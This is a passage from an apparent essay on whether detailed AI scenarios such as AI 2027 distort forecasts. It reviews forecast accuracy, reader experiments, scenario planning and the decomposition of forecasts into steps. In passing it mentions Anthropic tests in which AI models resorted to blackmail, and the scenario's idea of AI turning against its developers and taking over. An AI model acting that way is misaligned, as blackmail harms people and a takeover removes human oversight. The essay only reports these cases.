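If detail and smoothness make the progress in AI stories far too fast, *AI 2027* should have done worse than forecasts that gave only numbers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that it had done better. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but often still underestimated it.

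| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualized revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
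| AI researchers: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. The critics were right that the story was somewhat too fast overall. But at that pace, the world falls only about two to five months behind the scenario over 18 months, whereas Marcus had expected it to be wrong by "years if not decades". He had also thought that AI agents capable of serious help with AI research would probably remain unreliable demonstrations for years. He was partly right about 2025, when Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up research less than the story had predicted.

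By November 2026 this had changed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%.

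The team's forecasts had moved in both directions before this. The team pushed its dates back during 2025, then brought them forward in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. In November all three came to think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. But METR's estimate was uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of from 1.3 to 3 times.

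So a detailed scenario doesn't necessarily overestimate the pace of AI progress, and numerical forecasts without a story can greatly underestimate it. But one successful scenario can't show that detail improves forecasts, and the results in the table aren't independent tests. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last. It did, and forecasts based on the opposite assumption were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue for the same reason.

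The record also doesn't show that readers judged the details well. Anyone who gave the exact story a 30% chance in April 2025 was far too confident, however quickly AI has improved since. A reader who expected rapid progress because the theft by China was easy to picture may have reached a good estimate for a bad reason. These forecasts were also about how quickly AI would improve and how much money it would make, so they didn't test whether AI would turn against its developers and take over, which Marcus thought might never happen.

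## What experiments show about readers of AI narratives

To learn how an AI narrative affects its readers, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they believe afterwards, because the accuracy of a forecast doesn't show its effect on readers. Several studies since 2025 have come close to doing this, but most asked about attitudes instead of probabilities, and the texts they compared differed in much more than how detailed they were.

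### Experts who read a vivid passage

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", on a five-point scale. Each then read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

One text came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Field chose it as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Another, by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarized the fear that people will fail to make AI pursue human values. The third was an essay by Bill Joy that warned mainly about technologies other than AI. The last, a Wired article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

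After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned about AI, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field suggests that experts' worldviews are hard to shift.

The sample was too small to establish this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the average changes in two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's scenario could have had a smaller effect that the survey did not detect.

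The texts also differed in author and argument, so even a larger sample wouldn't have isolated the effect of vividness. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, which could reflect his reputation, his reasoning or his style.

Some of the experts argued with what they read. When asked what was least plausible, one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two others objected to predicting the future from past trends. Readers absorbed in a story are supposed to argue with it less, so a short excerpt may affect experts differently from a long story that someone has chosen to read.

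### Warnings and public opinion

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes the opinions of readers with no background in computer science. Four groups read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording.

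A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about the dangers of AI. The packet contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The table shows the average change in each opinion on a five-point scale.

| Opinion | Doomsday readers | Range across the four other groups |
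|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safer | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The first two changes in the Doomsday group are very unlikely to be due to chance. Hou and colleagues considered the third inconclusive, and it seems to be the opposite of what one would expect, since people agreed slightly less that humans might lose control. But the statements they rated after reading were more extreme. One statement before reading was that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, while one afterward was that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may have made them more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

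This experiment shows that reading a few pages can change people's opinions of AI, at least for a short time. It doesn't show that vividness caused the change, because the packet also contained evidence, such as the blackmail tests, that gave readers who hadn't heard of it a good reason to become less confident in AI safety. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference, so the articles' content seems to have mattered more than their style. But Hou and colleagues didn't test other ways of making a text vivid, such as adding characters, dates or a plot, and they didn't ask readers how probable any outcome was.

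The 2026 survey at a Harvard event did ask for a probability. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Before and after the event, 89 people answered a version of the AI Impacts question about human extinction that asked them to assume companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

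*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of AI existential risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The average rise was 12 percentage points among people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

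People also became more confident in their answers, especially newcomers. Kestin and Soares think this is consistent with people having updated their beliefs, not just become less certain. But a persuasive speaker could produce the same pattern without making estimates more accurate.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed without the event. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt expected to give a higher number. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he co-wrote both the book and the study. Even if the event caused the whole rise, the audience had heard arguments for and against a claim, not a story about how it might come true.

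In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied a different effect of alarming narratives, whether dramatic warnings about AI's future draw concern away from its current problems. According to DIZH, a digitalization initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People remained very concerned about current problems after reading the warnings. This is good evidence that one worry doesn't simply replace another, but people can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely.

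Alarming stories may also fail to persuade. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing them. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential. The researchers suggest that *AI 2027* seems unrealistic to many readers because people underestimate exponential growth. If so, a detailed account of very fast progress could make the core claim seem less likely. But their test compared themes, not levels of detail, and they were looking for ways to build public support for regulation.

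### How likely people find described failures

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, came closer to testing the effect of detail. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, many of them based on real incidents. Each of 960 people in the United States read one scenario in one of two versions, so about 20 people read each version of each scenario.

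The shorter version described only someone using Waso, for example to find nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Its readers had to think of something that could go wrong and rate how likely it was. The longer version also described a failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe that contained nuts. Its readers rated how likely "this hypothetical scenario or something similar" was to happen in the real world.

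People thought most of the failures were likely, whether they had imagined them or read about them. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write essays they were supposed to write themselves called this very likely, but only one person said the same about Waso summarizing an article in gibberish.

In an earlier survey that described AI risks more abstractly, people judged most of the risks unlikely. Li and colleagues suspect that their own participants gave higher ratings because the scenarios put the risks in a realistic context. This is possible, but the two surveys asked different people about different risks. The high ratings may also have been correct. So many people use chatbots that failures similar to many of these will almost certainly happen to somebody.

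Comparing the two versions doesn't test the effect of detail either, because one group of readers rated failures they had thought of themselves and the other rated failures that Li and colleagues had chosen. A test of detail would require both groups to rate the same failure.

The versions did allow a fairer comparison of the harms people thought of. People who read only about the search for nut-free recipes tended to name the same dangers as those who read that the recipe contained nuts. A brief description of the situation was apparently enough to make people think of the main dangers, and describing the failure added little.

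### Stories as a way to think of more harms

Stories can still help people who struggle to think of what might go wrong. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 45 people listed possible benefits and harms of a healthcare AI system. One group did this unaided. A second group first read short AI-generated stories about how such a system could help or harm people, and a third also discussed the stories with AI-simulated experts.

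Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i. If every answer is of the same type, H is 0. If all 17 types are equally common, H is about 4.1. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same spread.

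| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

Without stories, 79% of the answers were about poorer health, loss of a service or benefit, or loss of privacy. Some types of harm, such as political and cultural ones, came up only in the group that discussed the stories. The stories and discussions led people to name a wider range of benefits as well as harms.

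The groups were small, most participants had a technical background, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Participants may also have repeated harms that the stories or the simulated experts mentioned. Repeated harms would still help someone drawing up a list of things to check, but they would not show that stories make people more imaginative.

Zhao and colleagues measured the variety of harms, not how likely people thought they were, so we can't tell whether thinking of more harms also raised people's estimates, as unpacking often does.

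### An experiment that would test detail

No published experiment appears to have had people read more or less detailed versions of an AI scenario and then estimate the probability of the same core claim. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked how close a danger felt, not how likely it was. The Istanbul experiment showed that people can judge a story more likely than its outcome alone, but it did not show that reading the story makes the outcome seem more likely.

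A better test would randomly assign people to groups that read different texts and then answer the same question. For example, everyone could estimate the probability that a government will take control of a leading AI company before 2031, for any reason. The words "for any reason" would make clear that the question covers more than the events in the story.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
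| Plain claim | A government takes control of an AI company |
| Claim with a cause | It does so after a foreign state steals the company's software |
| Full story | Several pages about the theft and the takeover, with characters, dates and scenes |
| Several stories | Shorter stories about different futures, some without a takeover |

Participants should all start with the same page of background, including the possibility that a theft could lead to a takeover, so that the full story adds only invented details. If those who read the story still gave a higher average estimate of the probability than those who read the plain claim, it would be hard to explain the difference by what they had learned from the story.

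A fifth group could read an equally long and vivid story in which the government decides not to take control. Suppose this group's average estimate is 20%, while the average after the takeover story is 40%. Neither story contains evidence about what will happen, so at least one average must be wrong. If both groups instead gave higher estimates than the group that read the plain claim, just thinking about a takeover might make it seem more likely.

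Researchers should also ask how believable the text was, so that participants can say separately that they found it convincing. Asking some participants to estimate the probability of both the core claim and the full story would show whether they made a conjunction error, but they should estimate the core claim's probability first, so that the comparison doesn't affect their answer. Asking about the core claim again a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasts.

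The groups would have to be much larger than Field's. People's estimates of such events vary widely, perhaps with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two groups, researchers would need about 400 people in each. With 22 in each, the true difference would have to be about 21 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

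This experiment could show that detail changes estimates, but not which group's estimate was closest to the truth. To find that out, researchers could run it with many events that could happen within a year, then compare each group's estimates with what happened.

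## Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

If a detailed story makes its outcome seem too likely, a second story with a different ending might correct the mistake, because someone who can easily imagine two futures should be less sure of either. Companies and governments usually write scenarios in sets, partly for this reason. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace the practice to American and French government agencies in the 1950s and to the oil company Shell in the late 1960s. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

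### Using one bias against another

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker argued that scenarios seem to help by using some biases, such as conjunction fallacies, to counteract others, such as overconfidence.

Suppose a manager is 90% sure that her company will sell between 95,000 and 105,000 units next year, although her forecasts often miss by 20,000. She then reads one story in which a price war cuts sales to 80,000 and another in which a rival's bankruptcy raises them to 125,000. The details make both stories seem more likely than they are, so she widens her range to 80,000–125,000, which fits her record much better. But this works only if she overestimates the stories' likelihood by about as much as she was overconfident in her first range. More extreme stories could make her range too wide to be useful.

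Schoemaker tested the idea on business students, who gave ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question again. Schoemaker also ran two experiments on whether people's beliefs were coherent, which matters because his argument relies on people overrating detailed stories.

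In a 1996 study, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast things such as the murder rate in Chicago and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed that confidence in such studies tended to fall when people wrote their own scenarios and to rise when researchers supplied them. They suggested this was because people find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. If so, results like Schoemaker's may not apply to people who only read scenarios about AI. A wider range also isn't necessarily a better forecast, and Newby-Clark and colleagues list Schoemaker's study among those in which scenarios had no effect on accuracy.

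### Explaining a second outcome

The best evidence that a second story helps comes from an experiment in Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995). They gave 307 students the records of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, and asked how a taste for risk was related to success in the job. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records were no evidence that risk-takers did better or worse.

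Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities, one after the other. Finally, everyone estimated the actual relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive).

| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
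| Why risk-takers do worse | 5.9 |
| Why it makes no difference | 8.1 |
| Why risk-takers do better | 10.1 |
| Any two of these | 8.2 to 8.9 |

Explaining why risk-takers do better or worse moved the average by about two points, and explaining a second possibility moved it back. Explaining why there would be no difference worked just as well as explaining the opposite result.

Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second possibility leads people to consider further alternatives by themselves. When students wrote down their reasons, those who had explained two possibilities were as likely to mention the remaining one as students who had explained it. Students who explained "worse" and "no difference" also gave about the same ratings as those who explained "better" and "no difference". If they had simply been averaging their two explanations, the first group's ratings would have been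 lower. In another experiment, the effect depended on how plausible the alternative seemed.

But students who explained two possibilities were just as confident in their ratings as the others. The second explanation cancelled the influence of the first. This only returned students to the opinion they would probably have had anyway, which could have been wrong. A second AI scenario might likewise undo the effect of the first, but it wouldn't correct a reader who was overconfident before reading either one.

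### Pessimistic stories about one's own plans

People may ignore a second scenario if they don't like how it ends. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 78 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario about finishing a piece of coursework, then predict when they would actually finish. The worst-case scenarios contained almost six problems on average, and the realistic ones fewer than one. Yet the three groups' final predictions were about the same. In all, 67% of the students finished later than they had predicted.

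In another experiment, some students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, but their final predictions did not differ from those of students who wrote neither. On average, participants expected to finish 1.8 days before the deadline and actually finished 0.7 days before it. The best-case scenarios had them finishing 3.0 days early and the worst-case scenarios 0.4 days early, so they would have predicted more accurately by relying on the worst case.

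Students usually rated their pessimistic scenarios as less plausible, which could explain why they ignored them. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write scenarios about mailing their tax returns, some using likely events and others unlikely ones. Among those who wrote pessimistic scenarios, plausibility made no clear difference. They expected to mail their returns 14 days before the deadline if the scenario was plausible and 16 days before if it wasn't. With optimistic scenarios, the figures were 19 and 12 days. Newby-Clark and colleagues think people want to believe they will finish early, and assume they can overcome any obstacles.

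Other people's stories had a much stronger effect. Another 98 students each read one of the tax scenarios and predicted when its writer would mail the return. On average, those who read an optimistic story predicted 22 days before the deadline, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6 days before it. The writers typically mailed their returns about 12 days before the deadline. The readers had also seen the instructions telling the writer what kind of story to produce. A story about an AI disaster may therefore influence readers' estimates even when they know its author set out to describe a disaster.

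### Experts who compare several futures

In three workshops, Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real recommendations about investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert read one scenario, chosen partly at random, and discussed it in a group before judging the investments. Later that day, everyone saw all the scenarios and heard what the other groups had concluded.

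At the workshop held at an ocean port, 69% of judgments changed between the start and the end, but average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Confidence didn't clearly rise or fall at the first workshop either. The study had no control group, and no one will be able to tell for decades whether the judgments improved.

The experts' opinions tended to follow the scenario they were assigned. When experts changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if the group had found it wasteful. Being assigned a scenario was no evidence that it would come true, though experts may have learned something from the discussion, such as a new use for a railway line.

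Experts who had been certain changed only 37% of their judgments after working with one scenario, compared with 71% overall. They seemed the hardest to influence, but they also had less room to change, because someone who is already certain can't become more confident.

The scenarios did make experts more willing to keep their options open. At the third workshop, the share of recommendations to commit to specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%.

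An experiment on managing a fishery found a similar benefit. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) gave some people a planning tool based on scenarios and gave others a tool based on forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which work reasonably well across the range of possible futures. This seems to have been largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

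A robust plan can be a good choice even if nobody knows how likely each future is. But people may also choose one because a vivid disaster seems more likely than it is, and then give up too much to prevent it.

### Best and worst cases

A common way to present an uncertain future is to pair an optimistic scenario with a pessimistic one. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this practice with 68 business students. For each of six phones and tablets, the students saw a graph of weekly demand, forecast the next week's demand and decided how many to produce. Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students also read a pair of scenarios about each product, worded either mildly or strongly.

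| Group | Average forecast error | Expected total sales |
|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 665 units |
| Mildly worded pair | 24.3 units | 628 units |
| Strongly worded pair | 23.4 units | 643 units |

The scenarios made both the forecasts and the production decisions worse. They also did not reduce overconfidence, which Goodwin and colleagues measured by asking how likely demand was to fall within 5% of the forecast. For the steadier products, demand had a standard deviation of 12.5 units, so it would fall within 5% (about 6 units) of even the best possible forecast, 125, only 38% of the time. An answer of 80% implies a standard deviation of about 5 units. All but 6 of the 408 answers implied too little variation.

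People often mistake a random rise or fall for a trend, and the scenarios made this worse. For the steadier products, students raised their forecasts by about 1.1 units without scenarios, and 1.5 units with them, for each unit that the latest week's demand was above average. Goodwin and colleagues think the students believed whichever scenario matched the latest change, such as the optimistic one after a good week, and dismissed the other. The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness on average.

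Readers of AI scenarios could make the same mistake by believing the fast scenario after an impressive new model and the slow one after a disappointing model. But news about AI can be real evidence, whereas the changes in demand were only noise.

Showing people two opposing scenarios can also distort their forecasts for each. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming a particular scenario would come true. Their forecasts were more extreme, and they were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. This makes little sense, because reading about a slump doesn't change what would happen in a boom. If people use the two forecasts as the ends of a range, the contrast could by luck improve the range, because it widens it and such ranges are usually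 too narrow.

Forecasters may also have a reason to make their scenarios too similar. *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* (Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) found that decision-makers were more confident in a project team's expertise when the team's best and worst cases were close together.

### Too many believable futures

Someone who takes every scenario seriously can end up believing too many of them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. Considering these futures in detail made them seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities added up to more than 100%, as support theory predicts.

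The effect was stronger for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes generally forecast better, but their open-mindedness made it easier for them to believe several incompatible stories.

Making the probabilities add up to 100% doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that Canada will stay united and a 30% chance that it will break up. She then reads about three ways it could break up and gives them 20%, 15% and 15%. Together with her 70% for unity, the total is now 120%. If she scales everything down to 100%, she gets about 58% for unity and 42% for a break-up. Her estimate of a break-up has risen by about 12 percentage points even if she has learned nothing new.

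Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. In its first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, but warned them not to expect too much change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. Both improved accuracy, and probability training helped more.

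Thinking of more futures can therefore be part of good forecasting. But the scenario training also included warnings about the errors it might cause, so we can't tell how much the scenarios themselves helped.

### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid one, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, leaving about half for moderate progress.

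In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that all three scenarios assumed a lot of progress. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The survey had no option for little or no progress, so the choices themselves might have led experts to expect more.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so people who expected even less progress could choose the slow one. Other questions covered a wider range of possibilities, and adding more scenarios would have lengthened the survey and could have made the answers less reliable. Murphy also said that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

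Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the results gave little sign that the experts found the slow scenario too demanding. Bouchard replied that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording by asking only one version of the question.

Bouchard is right about this. The institute could test the effect by giving half the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. Because of partition dependence, the extra scenario might lower the probability these panelists give to rapid progress as well as to slow progress.

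Bouchard also thought the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence. His view looks less convincing now that AI has solved a major open problem in mathematics, which goes beyond what the scenario described for 2030. But this doesn't show whether the choice of scenarios influenced the answers in 2025.

Bouchard later raised a separate problem. The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that AI will end up somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios, and that 40% of the panel will call this slow. Another thinks there is a 40% chance that progress will be slow enough for everyone to choose the slow scenario, and a 60% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 40% for the slow scenario, although only the second is unsure what will happen.

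Murphy defended the question because it allowed the institute to reward accurate answers. But in December 2025 the institute changed how it reported the result. The report now says the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI is closest to the rapid scenario, which means the 23% is not the probability of rapid progress.

### When another scenario helps

An extra scenario is most likely to help if it has a different outcome on the question the reader cares about. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they branch only after AI has become extremely capable. Comparing them may help a reader think about whether people will keep control of AI, but not about whether such AI will arrive by 2027. For that question, she needs a believable story in which progress is much slower. CFG's five futures are more useful for that question because one of them is a slump.

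The scenarios should also be about equally detailed, like the diagnoses that Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare. If one outcome gets only a brief mention, readers can work out for themselves how it could happen. The students Hirt and Markman studied wrote their own explanations, but nobody has shown that just reading a second AI scenario works as well.

Writing down an estimate before reading a scenario also helps. If a reader gives a government takeover of an AI company a 15% chance beforehand and 35% afterwards, she can check whether a fact or just an exciting scene changed her mind.

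A government that uses scenarios only to test a policy may not need better probabilities. If a safety rule makes sense whether AI progress stalls, continues steadily or suddenly speeds up, the government can adopt it without a precise forecast. If the rule works in only one of these cases, the government still has to estimate how likely that case is.

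## Breaking a forecast into steps, and how that goes wrong

Forecasters can use decomposition to estimate how likely a scenario's outcome is, rather than rely on an impression of the whole story. They split the forecast into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and combine the estimates by the rules of probability. This can show that a vivid story depends on several doubtful events, but it can also make a likely outcome look almost impossible.

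### A worked example

Suppose someone reads this story about her country. In March 2028 an AI agent called Heron shuts down the country's largest port for nine days. A whistleblower reveals that the developer knew about the fault. A minister whose brother works at the port proposes a law requiring a licence to train the most powerful AI models. Parliament passes it in 2029, and it takes effect in 2030.

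She first writes down the core claim, that her country will require such licences by the end of 2030. She also writes down a direct estimate of 30% before doing any arithmetic.

Next, she sorts the details by crossing out each one and asking whether the story could still reach the core claim. It could without the name Heron, the port, the nine days or the minister's brother, so these are decoration. The whistleblower is harder to classify, because the law could pass without one, but a scandal would make it more likely to pass. She doesn't count the whistleblower as a step, but she allows for a possible scandal when she estimates the chance of a new law.

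Four steps remain. She puts them in order and estimates each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Estimate, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a serious accident by the end of 2028 | 60% | 60% |
| The government proposes a licensing law | 50% | 30% |
| Parliament passes it | 40% | 12% |
| It takes effect by the end of 2030 | 75% | 9% |

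The 9% covers only this route to the core claim, so she looks for others. If there is no serious accident (40%), she sees a 10% chance that the country will introduce licences for another reason, such as fear of foreign spies. That adds 4%. If there is an accident but the government proposes no law (30%), she sees a 10% chance that regulators will require licences under their existing powers, which adds 3%. She thinks any other route is too unlikely to matter. No two of these routes can happen together, so she can add their probabilities, which gives a total of 16%.

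This is about half her direct estimate. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) describes earlier research in which people in this position tended to settle on a number between the two. It is better to find out why the estimates differ. Our reader notices that she based her 40% for parliament on how AI bills do in ordinary times, although this one would have the government's support and follow a serious accident. She raises it to 60%, which brings the first route to 13.5% and the total to about 20%. She also realises that her direct estimate of 30% came mostly from picturing the port at a standstill, so she settles on 20%.

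With more steps, small changes in the probability of each step matter much more. If a forecast needs ten steps and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is about 11%. At 90% each, it is about 35%. Few people can tell whether an event several years away is 80% or 90% likely, but using 90% instead of 80% for each step more than triples the forecast's overall probability.

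A second route to the outcome makes the answer less sensitive to the probability given to each step. Suppose that if the ten-step chain fails, there is a 20% chance of reaching the outcome another way. The totals become 29% and 48%, so the higher one is now less than twice the lower.

### Does decomposition improve estimates?

Most of the experiments have tested estimates of quantities, not probabilities. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. People who answered in parts were generally more accurate, especially on questions they knew little about.

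MacGregor and Armstrong found that the method was less widely useful than this suggested. They gave ten problems to 280 people, some of whom estimated each quantity directly while others estimated parts of it. The table shows the typical error for seven of the problems. An error of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated in parts |
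|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but worsened estimates of three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that it works when the quantity is both extreme and uncertain, and when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The immigration problem didn't meet the second condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied, so if two parts are each 20% too high, the result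 is 44% too high.

Very small probabilities are extreme numbers too. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance of dying of botulism, about one in 100 million, but they didn't test such cases. Their results give less reason to expect that breaking a forecast into steps will improve it when the core claim has a probability of 20% or 30%.

Breaking an estimate into parts made people only slightly less overconfident. Those who estimated directly thought, on average, that 38.9% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. For those who estimated in parts, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. Connolly and Dean (1997) found that when programming students estimated how long their own projects would take, their ranges were much too narrow, whether they considered whole projects or subtasks.

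There is hardly any evidence on how well people can forecast an event by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. Most of the successes they mention came from splitting a series of figures into parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern, which is a very different task. They also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the separate judgments are less familiar than the overall one, or if there are so many that people get tired.

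The post suggests a small experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts, using decomposition on a randomly chosen subset. It estimates that this would take less than six hours. Until someone runs such an experiment on a reasonable scale, the best argument for decomposition is that it shows where two people disagree, not that it makes either of them more accurate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

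In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which makes the chance of passing all six about 2%. When Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

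In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to describe an error he had previously called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", in which someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities, and gets a number that is far too small.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why this happens. First, people estimate each stage by itself, without assuming the earlier ones went well. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the last two should be higher. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this don't raise their estimates enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.

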